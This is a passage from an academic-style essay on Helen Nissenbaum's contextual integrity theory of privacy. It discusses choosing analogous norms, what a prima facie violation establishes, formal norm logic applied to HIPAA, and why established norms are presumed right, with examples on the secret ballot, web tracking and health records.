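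Some survey evidence supports Prégent's caution. Wernick and colleagues, who discuss the objection, asked about the same kind of passenger screening in air and sea travel. Respondents tolerated a false positive rate of 14.7% in air travel but only 9.7% in sea travel, although a wrongly flagged passenger would face the same consequences. If people's expectations differ this much between airports and ferry terminals, an evaluator cannot assume that they carry over from libraries to search engines.

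Prégent's other objection is that even if everyone accepts the library comparison, American libraries had more than one norm to choose from. The Library Bill of Rights supports strict confidentiality, but the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the government obtain library records. Prégent argues that an evaluator in those years who put security above free inquiry could have picked the Act's rule and approved of state access to people's searches. Prégent also cites the sociologist James Rule, who thinks reasonable observers have almost no chance of agreeing on which norm should prevail.

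A new statute is poor evidence of a settled expectation, and other law favored confidentiality. Every American state protects the confidentiality of library records through a statute, its constitution or an opinion of its attorney general. The Act also opened the records only to the government, so even an evaluator who adopted its rule would find that a search company departed from the norm when it used people's queries to sell advertising. Prégent's objection therefore applies mainly to government access.

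It does expose an ambiguity in the word "prevailing". On Prégent's reading, Nissenbaum means the norm that deserves to prevail, and deciding which norm deserves to prevail is a moral judgement. An evaluator who makes that judgement at step 5 starts evaluating before finishing the description. It is safer to record each norm that has a real following in the context, compare the flow with all of them, and choose between them later.

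A search company could also accept the library comparison and use it against its users. People need a library card to borrow books, and they usually have to show identification to get one. If a search engine is a kind of library, the company could demand names, dates of birth and home addresses before letting anyone search. It could even complain that anonymous users, not the company, were breaking the norm.

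The natural reply is that libraries ask for identification because they lend books and want them back. A search is closer to browsing, which Zimmer notes librarians generally let people do anonymously. This reply depends on the reason for the identification rule, so the evaluator has to know why a library has each of its norms before applying any of them elsewhere. The reply is also awkward for Nissenbaum, because the comparison in her 2010 book covered borrowing records as well as catalogue searches.

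### When a bad comparison goes unnoticed

A mistaken comparison may do no lasting harm if the later evaluation corrects it. The evaluator examines how the practice affects people and the purposes of the context, and those effects do not depend on the analogue. For example, if someone flags a harmless search feature because no library ever offered it, the evaluation can clear it.

Prégent replies that this works in only one direction, because a practice reaches the evaluation only if someone has flagged it. An evaluator who compares search logs with a more permissive setting finds no departure and stops, approving a practice that the evaluation might have condemned. Someone who wants the practice approved can choose that comparison on purpose. This objection is sound against the nine steps of 2010.

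Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's glossary gives part of an answer, since it sends any flow that no norm covers to evaluation. Evaluators could build on this by using an analogy as a reason to examine a practice more closely, but never to clear it. Search logs had no norm of their own, so they would be evaluated whichever analogy anyone proposed, and the comparisons to libraries and newspapers would serve as arguments in that evaluation. The drawback is that evaluators would have to examine many harmless new practices in full.

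Such a rule would also give evaluators a way to proceed when they cannot find a norm. Nissenbaum conceded in 2019 that finding one is sometimes impossible, but she answered that rival accounts of privacy do no better in those cases. Prégent goes further and argues that the procedure cannot judge a new technology that overturns the norms and values of a context. For less radical changes, the remaining weakness is that a company can insist that its practice is not new and that an existing norm already covers it, for example by describing web search as a kind of shopping. The evaluator then has to return to the evidence about the context, starting with what the company tells the public it offers and what its users think they are doing.

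## What a prima facie violation establishes

After describing a flow and looking for the norm that governs it, an evaluator may find that the flow conforms to the norm, that it breaches the norm, or that no norm covers it. The evaluator's next step depends on which of these is true.

### Conformance, breach and gap

Under Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's protocol, the analysis ends if the flow conforms. For example, when a doctor sends a patient's blood results to the specialist treating the patient, the evaluator notes which norm permits this and stops. It is worth checking for other norms first, because a flow can satisfy one norm and break another. Failing to share information can also break a norm. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) points out that society depends on rules that call for information to flow as well as rules that restrict it. If a doctor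 ought to report a case of tuberculosis and doesn't, an evaluator who examines only the messages people sent will miss the breach.

If the flow breaches a norm, the evaluator records which parameter departs from it, then evaluates the practice with a presumption against it. Nissenbaum imagines the US Census Bureau sharing its raw data with the immigration authorities. She would call this a prima facie violation but would not necessarily end the analysis there, because many new flows do a great deal of good.

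A gap, where the existing norms are incomplete or the practice is truly new, also leads to evaluation. After a breach, the defender of the new practice must show that it is better than what it replaces, but in a gap neither side has a presumption in its favour because there is no settled norm. The evaluator also does not have to find an older practice for comparison. By 2019 Nissenbaum had concluded that many flows have no sensible precursor, and that an analyst can describe such a flow by its five parameters and then directly assess the interests, values and contextual ends.

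Companies have a reason to claim that no norm applies when they have breached one, because a breach has to be justified. A clinic that sells appointment records to an insurer might argue that no norm yet covers data from its new booking software. But patients expect confidentiality from the clinic whatever software it uses, so the sale is a breach and the clinic has to justify it.

### How permissions and prohibitions combine

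Several norms may apply to one flow, and the nine steps include no method for combining them. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, puts some aspects of the theory into formal logic so that a computer can check messages against a set of norms. *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) extends that logic to cover large parts of two American laws, one on financial privacy and one on health privacy.

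The logic has permissive norms, called positive, and prohibitive norms, called negative. Under a permissive norm, someone may send a message *if* a condition holds. Under a prohibitive norm, they may send it *only if* a condition holds. For example, a norm might permit a clinic to send health information if the recipient keeps it confidential. Another norm could still permit the clinic to send it without that condition. If the first norm used "only if" instead, confidentiality would be required even when another norm permitted the message.

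A message complies if it satisfies at least one permissive norm and all the prohibitive ones. Writing P for permissive norms and N for prohibitive norms:

message complies = (P₁ or P₂ or P₃ …) and (N₁ and N₂ and N₃ …)

Each norm has a description, which picks out messages by the roles of the people involved and the type of information, and a condition on what has already happened or must happen later, such as the patient's authorisation. A message satisfies a permissive norm only if it fits the description *and* meets the condition. A prohibitive norm requires that *if* a message fits the description, it meets the condition. A message that doesn't fit the description satisfies the prohibitive norm automatically, much as a driver with no passengers satisfies the rule that all passengers must wear seat belts.

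Suppose a psychotherapist sends a patient's session notes to the patient's family doctor, who wants to use them to choose a treatment. The American health privacy law, HIPAA, permits health professionals to disclose health information for treatment. *GoldCoin* (2024), a project that grounds language models in privacy law, considers an ordinary case in which one doctor sends another a patient's blood test results to plan treatment, and finds that HIPAA permits it. But HIPAA has a special rule for psychotherapy notes. According to Loma Linda University Health's *Psychotherapy Notes*, a provider must get an authorisation before disclosing them, with a few exceptions such as some training programmes. The table applies only these two norms and leaves out the exceptions.

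| Message | Permissive norm: health information may go out for treatment | Prohibitive norm: psychotherapy notes may go out only with authorisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood results, to the family doctor for treatment | Satisfied | Satisfied, since these are not psychotherapy notes | Complies |
| Psychotherapy notes, to the family doctor for treatment, without authorisation | Satisfied | Broken | Does not comply |
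| The same notes, with authorisation | Satisfied | Satisfied | Complies |
| Blood results, to a researcher for a study | Not satisfied | Satisfied | Does not comply |

The therapist's message does not conform without an authorisation, even though the treatment rule permits it. An evaluator who checked only the treatment rule would have recorded the message as conforming.

The 2006 logic could not express the treatment rule because it could not represent the purpose of a disclosure. DeYoung and colleagues added purposes, arranged in a hierarchy, so that a disclosure made to give a blood test counts as a disclosure for treatment. They also added clock time, which let them express the financial law's requirement that a bank send its customers a privacy notice at least once a year. They wrote this as a limit of 365 days, so a bank violates the rule if it lets more than 365 days pass without sending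 a notice.

This logic does not weigh reasons, so a broken prohibition blocks a message however good the reasons for sending it. A legislator who wants an exception for emergencies has to write it into the norm. *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017) describes software for preventing data leaks that works on the same principle: it allows flows that follow the norms and blocks all others. Its example of a breach is a professor who gives a teaching assistant a student's confidential medical record. If the student had severe epilepsy and the assistant supervised the laboratory, there might be a good case for telling the assistant about it, but the software could not consider that case because it treats every prima facie violation as final.

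The logic also treats gaps more strictly than the glossary does. A message that no norm mentions, like the blood results sent to the researcher, has no permission, so it fails without any evaluation. Refusal is a sensible default for a hospital's computer system, which handles a known range of messages and can pass odd cases to a person. But if the same default were applied to privacy in general, every new kind of communication would count as a violation until somebody wrote a rule for it.

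### Two meanings of "prima facie"

Prima facie is Latin for "at first sight". In law, a prima facie case is one that will succeed unless the other side answers it. A presumption works similarly. Courts may presume that someone who has been missing for years is dead, but if that person turns up alive, the presumption disappears entirely.

The philosopher W. D. Ross used "prima facie" differently in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross held that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repairing the harm we do and helping others, and that these can conflict. If you have promised to meet a friend and come across a road accident on the way, you should stop and help, but the promise still counts. Ross thought you would properly feel "not indeed shame or repentance, but certainly compunction", and that you should make it up to your friend. He called such duties prima facie but apologised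 for the term, because it suggests an appearance that may turn out to be an illusion. He meant a real moral reason that stronger reasons can outweigh, which many philosophers now call a *pro tanto* reason.

If a prima facie violation of privacy creates only a presumption that the practice is wrong, an evaluation can show that nothing was wrong with it. If the violation is a reason against the practice in Ross's sense, it still counts against the practice even when the practice is justified.

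Nissenbaum's wording mostly supports treating a prima facie violation as a presumption that the new practice is wrong. In Internet2's extracts from the 2010 book, she writes that "this presumption could be overcome" if someone can demonstrate the new practice's moral superiority, and people may then accept the prima facie violation as morally legitimate. In her 2007 essay, she calls a violation "a warning signal". The glossary is more tentative still, saying only that a breach shows a prima facie violation "may have occurred". On this reading, a violation is a reason to examine the practice, but it gives no reason for regret if the practice turns out to be justified.

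There is some evidence that a violation of contextual integrity leaves something to answer for even when there are good reasons for it. Nissenbaum argued in a 2004 article that public surveillance violates a right because it violates contextual integrity, and we usually think that overriding a right leaves something to answer for. But her 2010 version of the right requires only that information move as people expect *for the most part*, so a single justified exception does not infringe it.

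Nissenbaum's procedure also differs from Ross's in what the evaluator weighs. In 2007 she wrote that a threat to the ends of a context must weigh heavily against a change. The evaluator weighs the damage to those ends, such as medical care or democratic voting. A broken norm prompts the evaluator to look for that damage but carries no weight itself, whereas a broken promise does for Ross.

In practice the two readings often agree, because the evaluation counts harm to the people concerned. If a hospital's new system for sharing records saves lives but embarrasses some patients, the embarrassment counts against it on either reading. The readings differ when a breach does no harm. Suppose a clinic passes its patients' records to a cancer registry without telling them, the registry keeps the records secure, and the research is valuable. On Ross's view the patients still have a complaint, because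 the clinic let them believe something false about where their records would go. On the presumption view they have no complaint once the practice passes the evaluation, unless the deception counts against the clinic under a principle such as autonomy, which is also part of the evaluation.

### Whether a justified breach violates privacy

Nissenbaum's definitions differ on whether a clinic that was right to break an informational norm still violated its patients' privacy. In the 2010 book, people violate contextual integrity when they breach informational norms, so the clinic violated privacy, though for a good reason. In the 2007 essay, they violate it only when they breach the norms "unjustly", so the clinic did not violate privacy. The 2019 definition refers to the breach of legitimate norms, so the answer depends on whether the norm was still legitimate when the clinic broke it.

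The 2007 answer fits best with Thesis 1. If a justified breach still violated privacy, every useful departure from a norm would trade some privacy for something else, a view Nissenbaum rejects. She therefore defends disease reporting by appealing to the ends of health care, rather than by claiming that other people's interests outweigh the patient's. On this account, when a doctor reports a patient's tuberculosis, the patient loses confidentiality but not privacy.

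A patient who told a doctor something in confidence and then got an unwelcome call from a health official may find it hard to accept that the flow was appropriate. Using separate words for the two findings makes the distinction clearer. "Breach" means that the flow departed from the norm, which remains true whatever the evaluation concludes. "Violation", without "prima facie", is best kept for a breach that the evaluation has failed to justify.

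Whether a practice violates a norm can also change over time. The first doctors to report infectious patients departed from a norm of strict confidentiality. Where the law has long required reporting and patients know about it, the norm now includes an exception for such reports, so a doctor who reports a case follows the norm and has no breach to justify.

The nine steps end with a recommendation for or against the practice and do not cover what the people affected are owed. Ross's account suggests some answers. The doctor could tell the patient about the report before making it, explain why, and send no more than the authorities need. If the patient loses a job because of the report, the authority that required it might owe some help. Nissenbaum's theory can support much of this without Ross, because patients who learn of secret reports may stop going to the doctor, which damages the ends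 of health care. But that argument depends on what patients will do next, so it gives no reason to apologise to a patient who would keep seeing the doctor anyway, or to the family of a patient who has died. Ross's account does, because the doctor broke an assurance.

How much people are owed should depend on what they had reason to expect when they gave the information. Taxpayers know that the law requires them to file returns and that the tax authority will read them, so the authority owes them no apology for doing so. A patient who gave information before a hospital changed its rules has a stronger claim than one who gives it afterwards. Even if the hospital can justify a new use of records, it may therefore have reason to exclude the older records or ask the earlier patients first.

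### What public anger is evidence of

The 2010 book claims that protest and resistance to new information systems "invariably can be traced to breaches" of informational norms. Nissenbaum explains this by arguing that norms shape what people expect, so conduct that breaks them meets with surprise, shame, anger or even punishment.

In the 2007 essay, she tests the idea on electronic road tolls. Defenders of toll tags argued that drivers lose no privacy, since anyone can see them on the road. But a collector who took cash did not know who the drivers were, and at most might remember for a while a car's colour, roughly when it passed and how many people were in it. A radio tag identifies the vehicle to a central database that also holds credit card details and past journeys, keeps a permanent record, and may give many other people access to it. The recipients, the type of information and the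 terms of its transfer have all changed, which explains why drivers might object even though they were always in plain view.

"Invariably" is too strong. People get angry about flows they wrongly believe exist, as when a rumour spreads that a phone app is recording their conversations. They also stay calm about flows they have not heard of, as most airline passengers in the EU do about the screening of their bookings. Anger is evidence that people think someone has broken a norm, but an evaluator still has to find out what the flow is and compare it with the norm.

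On Zimmer's account of the early theory, a privacy complaint is sound only if there has been a breach. It does not follow that a breach is enough to make the complaint sound. Members of a parliament who were used to keeping their expense claims confidential might be furious when a newspaper published them. They would be right that the newspaper had broken an expectation, but the publication might still be justified. Their anger shows how far the flow departed from what they were used to, but not whether they were entitled to that confidentiality. Similarly, drivers' unease about toll tags is a reason to examine the system, but the examination must also count any improvement in traffic and any savings in collecting tolls.

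Nissenbaum notes that pointing out the change is sometimes enough, because the people responsible then reverse or soften it. A toll authority that had never thought about its records might agree to delete each driver's records after billing, without anyone having to settle whether keeping them was wrong.

### Conforming to a norm that is not legitimate

The procedure examines breaches closely but does not examine conforming flows further, which conflicts with the theory's own definition of privacy. In 2019 Nissenbaum wrote that contextual integrity is preserved when flows conform to *legitimate* norms, whereas the glossary requires only that they conform to the relevant norms. Suppose doctors in some place customarily give a married woman's diagnosis to her husband before they give it to her. A doctor who follows the custom conforms, so under the protocol contextual integrity is maintained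 and the evaluation ends. If the custom is not legitimate, the 2019 definition does not support that conclusion.

Counting only legitimate norms as relevant would remove the conflict, but the protocol examines legitimacy during the evaluation, which a conforming flow never reaches. The evaluator would have to judge every norm before using it, and the comparison would no longer quickly sort the flows that need attention from those that don't. Judging every norm would take considerable work, since Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, hold that norms are legitimate insofar as they support the ends, purposes and values of their context.

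Nissenbaum's lecture slides from November 2025 suggest a better solution. They first define contextual integrity as conformity with entrenched norms, which she calls a first approximation, and then give a full definition that requires the norms to be justifiable. If the protocol's comparison is the first approximation, its result should be provisional. A breach raises a presumption against the practice, conformance raises one in its favour, and evidence against the norm can overturn either. The glossary comes close to allowing this, because it requires evaluation when the relevant norms are "unclear", and a norm is arguably unclear if many of the people subject to it reject it.

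An evaluator who works this way would report that a conforming practice "departs from no established norm", not that it "respects privacy". The difference matters most when a company can shape the customs by which it is judged. Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that the theory would systematically favour data-hungry corporations if courts adopted it as a legal standard. A court that took conformance as proof that a practice was acceptable would give such companies a complete defence once their own practices became the norm.

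## Why established norms are presumed right

Under Nissenbaum's procedure, a breach counts as wrong until the evaluation clears it. How hard it is to justify a new practice depends on which of her formulations one uses. In 2004 Nissenbaum wrote that the established norms represent "a settled rationale for a certain context that we ought to protect" unless there are powerful reasons to change. The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel (2022) quotes this sentence in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* to explain what makes such an approach conservative. The 2010 book sets a lower bar, requiring someone who wants to depart from a norm to show that the new practice is morally superior. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) quotes her condition that it be "shown more effective" in promoting the values and purposes of the context.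 A small improvement satisfies this later wording, so the old norm is favored only when the two are equally good, but the same improvement might not be a powerful enough reason under the 2004 wording.

The framework presumes that established norms are right, and Nissenbaum admits that without an evaluation it is "inherently conservative". This presumption can count even against tools built to protect privacy. *When PETs misbehave* (2023) examines three uses of privacy-enhancing technologies, software meant to limit what others learn about people, and finds that each leads to a prima facie violation because it enables flows that contravene existing norms. The article adds that a breach can benefit society when the old norm was undermining the ends of its context. Since established norms can do that, the presumption in their favour needs a defence. There are several defences, and they support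 different norms.

### Experience, reliance and purpose

The first defence is that people have applied a lasting norm to more cases than any evaluator could think of. Over generations, doctors learned what to keep quiet about, partly from patients who stayed away because they didn't trust their doctor. *Technology as uncharted territory* traces the framework's "measured conservatism" to the idea that established norms often reflect the accumulated experience of a context. It extends this idea from information to a field's methods, procedures and standards of excellence, and argues that developers should also respect these when they bring AI into the field.

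Experience improves a norm only if the people it harms notice the harm, complain and have some chance of changing the norm. According to *Technocracy, pseudoscience and performative compliance* (2023), Nissenbaum acknowledges that some norms result from unequal power struggles and that others are recent or still in flux. She also allows, in her 2019 article, that a norm may be commanded instead of emerging by itself. A rule that a ministry issued last spring may already govern a context before anyone has had time to find out what is wrong with it. The argument from experience therefore supports old norms that the people living under them could have changed, but gives little support to others.

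People also rely on norms. A patient mentions a drinking problem because the doctor is supposed to keep it confidential, and can't take the remark back if the clinic later changes its rules. Reliance is a reason to respect new norms as well as old ones, and even some reason to respect bad ones, since people can rely on a custom that nobody should have adopted. But it applies only to what people have already done. If the clinic announces a new rule and applies it only to later appointments, it has not let anyone down, and a patient who dislikes the rule needs some other objection.

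Nissenbaum bases the presumption on more than reliance. In the extracts from her 2010 book that Internet2 posted, she writes that people's expectations are shaped by habit and convention, but also by a "general confidence" that familiar information flows support the moral and political principles that organise social life. That confidence distinguishes these expectations from mere habit.

The argument she uses most is that established norms serve the purposes of their context. Confidentiality, for example, encourages patients to tell doctors what they need to know to treat them. In her 2010 book, she advises comparing old and new practices by how well each promotes the values of the context. The context's purposes are therefore both a reason to presume that established norms are right and the standard for judging whether a new practice is better.

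Purposes alone, though, don't seem able to support a presumption. An evaluator who knows that a norm serves its context doesn't need to presume that it does. One who doesn't know can only infer it from the fact that the norm has lasted, which is the argument from experience. That argument gives a reason to guess that a norm is worth protecting before anyone has checked, and the context's purposes explain why it is worth protecting if the guess is right.

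Some writers do not presume that established norms are right. *Do patients and research subjects have a right to receive their genomic raw data?* starts from a liberal egalitarian theory of rights, in which privacy is valuable as a means to other things, and is openly sceptical that existing informational norms are morally binding. Suppose a laboratory has always given patients an interpreted report and kept the raw sequence. On this approach, that custom does little to settle whether patients are entitled to the sequence. This seems right if the evaluator has carefully worked through the relevant considerations. The presumption is more useful to an evaluator who may have missed some, such as the risk that patients will misread raw data and act on it.

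### Who should have to argue

Presuming that established norms are right also puts the burden of proof on a company that wants to change a flow of information. The company knows what it is planning, expects to profit and chooses the timing, while the people affected are scattered and may not have heard of the plan. If evaluators presumed that the change was harmless, those people would have to prove damage done by a system they cannot inspect. It is fairer, and usually easier, to have the company show that the change is harmless.

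*Technocracy, pseudoscience and performative compliance* gives another reason to be cautious about the company's own calculations. It criticises a method for assessing privacy risks from NIST, the American standards agency, partly because the method leaves so much to the assessor's discretion. An organisation that weighs benefits against risks afresh each time can justify abandoning norms that took a long time to form. The article concedes the irony that the norms themselves came out of something like a risk assessment.

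The presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever wants change, who is not always the one who profits. For example, patients who ask to read their own charts in a hospital that has never allowed it would have to justify departing from its norm. If profit is the reason for the burden, the burden should fall on whoever profits, including a company that gains a great deal from a practice no norm covers. Nissenbaum gives neither side a presumption in such cases, so profit cannot be her main reason for favouring established norms.

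A party with lawyers and data can also meet a burden of proof more easily, which gives some support to Diamantis's prediction that courts applying the theory would favour corporations. Once a company's practice has become customary, the burden can even shift to its customers, because they are then the ones asking for change.

### Chesterton's fence and Burke's inheritance

The English essayist G. K. Chesterton gave the best-known statement of this sort of caution in *The Thing* (1929). A reformer comes upon a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer tells him to go away and think, and says he may get permission to destroy the fence once he can explain what it is for.

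Edmund Burke made a broader case for relying on tradition in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), which he wrote against people who were redesigning a country from first principles. He thought that each person's own stock of reason was small, and that people did better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". He accepted that a state must be able to change in order to preserve itself, but he wanted reformers to repair old institutions and keep what they could.

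Chesterton and Burke differ over what happens after the reformer has done the research. One of Nissenbaum's examples is the norm against asking co-workers what they earn, even when they are friends. Suppose a reformer studies this norm and concludes that it spares people some envy and also helps employers pay unequal wages. Chesterton would have no further objection in principle, because the reformer now knows what the norm is for. Burke would suspect that it had other effects the reformer had not found, and might suggest publishing pay bands before anyone's salary.

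Nissenbaum's "settled rationale" sounds more like Burke than Chesterton, because it attributes a norm's wisdom to the long experience of many people. But her procedure lets the presumption disappear entirely once someone shows that a new practice serves the context better, which is closer to Chesterton. Burke would still give some weight to an institution's age after that comparison. Nissenbaum's usual appeal to the purposes of a context fits either of them, since Chesterton wants the reformer to discover the purpose and Burke assumes there is one.

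Chesterton's fence is also a poor analogy for some norms. Someone built the fence, presumably for a reason, but nobody decided that co-workers should keep quiet about their pay. That custom may have no original reason, even if it has useful effects.

### O'Neill's scale

Elizabeth O'Neill, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, applies a version of Chesterton's fence to customs, including those nobody designed. Van de Poel quotes her as saying that when nobody can explain an established custom, "we should be cautious as we go about modifying or eliminating it". Someone may have introduced it for a purpose, or it may have arisen by accident and lasted because it was useful.

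In *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* (2022), O'Neill extends Nissenbaum's theory from privacy to everything that technology affects. She defines a context as having integrity to the extent that its norms and practices advance the shared ends of the people in it, where "ends" means everything that someone values. Integrity is then a matter of degree, and a society might have a moderate amount of it in education and little in its legal system.

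O'Neill's evaluator first asks which established norms a technology is likely to disrupt, including norms that hold across several contexts. Any such disruption is a prima facie violation. The evaluator then considers how the technology would affect individuals' ends, and after that the ends people share, both within the context and in society generally. If the disrupted norm was hindering shared ends, there was no genuine violation. Finally, the evaluator reaches a verdict, which may involve rejecting the society's ends altogether on ethical grounds. Nissenbaum's nine steps also end with a verdict, but O'Neill is more explicit that it can rest on values the people concerned do not hold.

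O'Neill (2023), in *Balancing Caution and the Need for Change*, adds that people nearly always have a reason to look for improvements. For thousands of years nobody could do much to stop women dying in childbirth, yet anyone who wished they would not die had a reason to consider whether something could be done differently. The presumption in favor of established norms is compatible with this search, but it affects how confident people should be before they act on what they find.

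She does not think the presumption is equally strong for every norm. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's glossary sends all breaches to evaluation in the same way, whereas O'Neill would have the evaluator begin with more or less caution, depending mainly on the following:

- *Age.* The older a norm is, the more likely it is that important ends depend on it, and the more time society has had to discover and reduce its bad effects. Evaluators should check the date, because people often take recent customs for traditions. O'Neill's examples include the practices around photography and the nuclear family.
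- *Understanding.* The better we understand what a norm does, the more confidently we can change it, even if it is very old.
- *Changed conditions.* The more the environment has changed, the weaker the initial reason to defer to the norm. O'Neill added this in reply to van de Poel.

A practice's age can be a poor guide to how much depends on it. The internet is young, but so much now relies on it that careless changes could do great damage. O'Neill accepts such dependence as a separate reason for caution, which also weakens as we come to understand how other things depend on the practice.

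Her second factor makes the presumption weak when we know exactly why a norm exists, even if the reason is excellent. The norm is still safe, because we can defend it directly. O'Neill's scale measures how far to trust a norm without knowing the reasons for it, so a low score is no evidence that the norm is bad.

### Norms that serve the powerful, and the cost of waiting

Van de Poel sympathizes with caution and compares O'Neill's rule to a precautionary principle. But he points out that a norm can survive because it is useful to the powerful or to the existing social order, even if it is deeply immoral.

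In British elections before 1872, voters declared their choice aloud and officials wrote it down, so a landlord could find out how his tenants had voted. The custom was centuries old and had respectable defenders, including John Stuart Mill, who argued that voters owe the public an account of how they use the vote. An evaluator in 1870 who relied on the custom's age would have started with a strong presumption in favour of open voting, although it had lasted partly because it suited landlords.

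His other objection is that reformers sometimes do more harm by waiting than by acting too soon. Climate change is his example, because the norms that people developed before environmental damage was a major concern may be useless for dealing with it, or worse. (He also raises cases in which a technology does harm without breaching any norm, a separate difficulty for the procedure.)

O'Neill replies that her approach is conservative only in a limited sense. It judges norms by the ends people have now, so it gives no reason to return to old ways unless doing so would advance those ends. Changed conditions weaken the presumption, and the evaluation can overturn even an ancient tradition. On her account, artificial wombs might even replace pregnancy if they served people's ends better.

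This is a good answer to the charge that old norms are immune from criticism, but a less convincing reason to presume them right. O'Neill recommends looking into a norm's origins to see how entrenched it is, but her scale doesn't account for whose interests kept it going. Her claim that society will have reduced a norm's bad effects over time also assumes that someone able to reduce them cared. A simple fix would be to count only the years in which the people a norm harmed could have challenged it. Open voting would then lose most of the presumption in its favor, since most British adults had no vote before 1872, and the tenants who did vote were the people it exposed.

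The objection about delay is harder to answer. Changed conditions lower the presumption, but the old norm still stands while the evaluator investigates, and O'Neill sets no limit on how long that may take. In matters of privacy the delay is often tolerable, because disclosure is hard to undo. A hospital that keeps its records closed this year can open them next year, but it cannot recall copies it has already sent out. But during an outbreak of disease, a week spent deciding whether hotels may share their guest lists could lead to deaths. And if the norm is to delete records, waiting destroys the information at issue. It therefore makes sense to count irreversibility against the particular change or delay that would cause it. Building it into the presumption would favour withholding information in general, which Nissenbaum's first thesis rules out.

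Van de Poel also doubts that shared ends are the right standard. People can be mistaken in what they value, or more important moral considerations can outweigh it. He suggests, as one alternative, asking whether a technology supports important human capabilities. O'Neill's last step allows this question, but an evaluator who asks it is no longer relying on contextual integrity. Some researchers would rather build such considerations into the theory. PrivaCI, the theory's research network, summarises a session of talks that proposed combining contextual integrity with theories of human capabilities and of power.

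### The secret ballot and web tracking

Suppose an election office proposes an app that lets voters check their recorded ballots for errors at home. But an employer or a violent husband could demand to see the screen, so the app would breach the norm that nobody can find out how another person voted.

The secret ballot's age counts in its favor. Two Australian colonies adopted it in 1856 and Britain in 1872, and voters there have since had many chances to get rid of it. We also understand it fairly well. Nissenbaum writes in the 2010 extracts that attempts to bring new technologies into elections have shown how the existing practices strike a "delicate balance" between confidentiality, accuracy and protection against coercion. Those attempts taught people part of what the old practices were for.

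Many people now vote by post, and nearly every voter has a phone that can photograph a ballot. Cameras make it easier to buy or coerce votes, so these changes strengthen the presumption, even though by O'Neill's rule they should weaken it. An evaluator has to ask whether the change has removed the problem that the norm dealt with. If it has made the problem worse, the norm deserves more protection. The election office would therefore have to show that its app gives voters no way to prove their choice to anyone else, not just argue that the rule dates from the age of paper.

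Web tracking is a recent practice, dating from the 1990s. Many websites let advertisers record what visitors read, and companies treat this as normal as long as the site posts a notice. Suppose a browser maker blocks tracking by default, as Apple did in Safari in 2020 for third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers recognise a browser from one site to the next. A publisher might complain that this breaches a norm, since withholding information can also be a breach. Survey respondents disliked data flows that a privacy policy permitted, so it is doubtful that tracking with notice was ever a norm in Nissenbaum's sense, but assume it was.

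Web tracking is about 30 years old, but for many of those years the people it affected did not know about it. Nissenbaum (2015) describes ordinary users' outrage as they learned about such practices, which the *Wall Street Journal* began investigating in 2010 in its series *What They Know*. People can't correct a custom they have never heard of, so its survival in the early years is little evidence that it is right. The function of tracking is also known. The Online Publishers Association, a trade body, explained to the American government that targeted advertising subsidises its members' journalism and other content.

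Google told the same government consultation that new internet services bring "equally rapid shifts in consumer expectations". Companies like this argument because it lets them treat each new practice as something customers have already accepted. But if expectations change as quickly as the services do, each expectation is only a few years old and reflects hardly any accumulated experience. Google's argument is therefore a reason to presume very little in favor of the norms of online advertising.

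Publishers' reliance on tracking still matters, because many depend on the income. The browser maker should warn them and perhaps phase the change in, but it need not treat tracking as settled wisdom. Uncertainty about how either change would turn out would be a good reason to hold back the ballot app but a poor one to hold back the browser.

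## When breaking the norm is justified

The presumption in favour of an established norm holds until someone shows that a practice that breaks it is better. To judge this, an evaluator considers in turn how the new practice affects the people concerned, whether it respects moral and political principles, and how it affects the purposes of the context.

### Effects, principles and ends

Suppose a hospital proposes to let employers look up their job applicants' diagnoses. In 2019 Nissenbaum listed such employers among the outsiders interested in health records, along with marketers of a new drug and dating site users who want healthy partners.

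The evaluator first identifies the gains and losses. Employers would have fewer absences to cover. Healthy applicants would find work more easily, and applicants with a chronic illness would find it harder. Embarrassment counts as a loss, and shifts in power matter too. An employer who knows about a worker's depression has power over that worker, even if the employer never mentions it.

Some of the people affected may have no dealings with the hospital. de Groot (2024), in *A contextual integrity approach to genomic information*, points out that one person's genetic test also discloses facts about relatives. de Groot compares this to the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which 270,000 Facebook users agreed to share their data and the firm obtained data on 87 million. If the hospital's records contained genetic results, an employer might learn about the health risks of an applicant's sister,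 who might already work there.

Besides weighing total gains and losses, Nissenbaum (2015) applies moral and political principles, asking who benefits, who bears the losses, and whether a shift in power is fair. Here the ill applicants bear nearly all the losses, and power shifts to the side that already had more. The applicants also lose some autonomy, because they can no longer decide whether a future employer learns of an illness. Her principles also include equality, civil liberties and democracy, which matter more in other cases.

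The evaluator then considers the purpose of health care. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, move from one doctor to the next or never seek advice. They get worse treatment, and some of them pass on infections that a doctor would have caught. The hospital's plan would therefore undermine the hospital's purpose, however much it helped employers.

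Nissenbaum thinks most disputes about privacy leave out this consideration. In her 2007 essay, she complained that many philosophical theories give no help when a practice both threatens privacy and does some good, which leaves "a free-for-all of preferences" among interested parties. In her 2010 book, she warned that the more powerful parties usually win such contests.

A single event can fall under all three headings. A patient who stays away from the doctor suffers a loss, has less real choice about treatment, and goes without the care that the context exists to provide. Adding these up counts one harm three times. Step 8 of the 2010 procedure, in the extracts that Internet2 posted, suggests a better method, which is to reconsider the moral and political findings in light of the context's ends. The evaluator can record the missed appointment once and then ask how much it matters that people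 are avoiding a hospital rather than a shoe shop.

### How much better the new practice must be

In the 2010 book, someone who wants to overturn the presumption must demonstrate the "moral superiority" of the new practice. An evaluator can easily slip into a weaker test, such as accepting any practice that is no worse than the old one, or any that does more good than harm in total, regardless of who benefits.

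Suppose a school shares pupils' marks only with the pupils, their parents and their teachers. A software company offers a free homework program in exchange for the marks, which it will use to sell private tutoring. The teachers expect the program to work about as well as the one they already pay for. The company expects to earn a great deal, and some families will get unwelcome sales calls.

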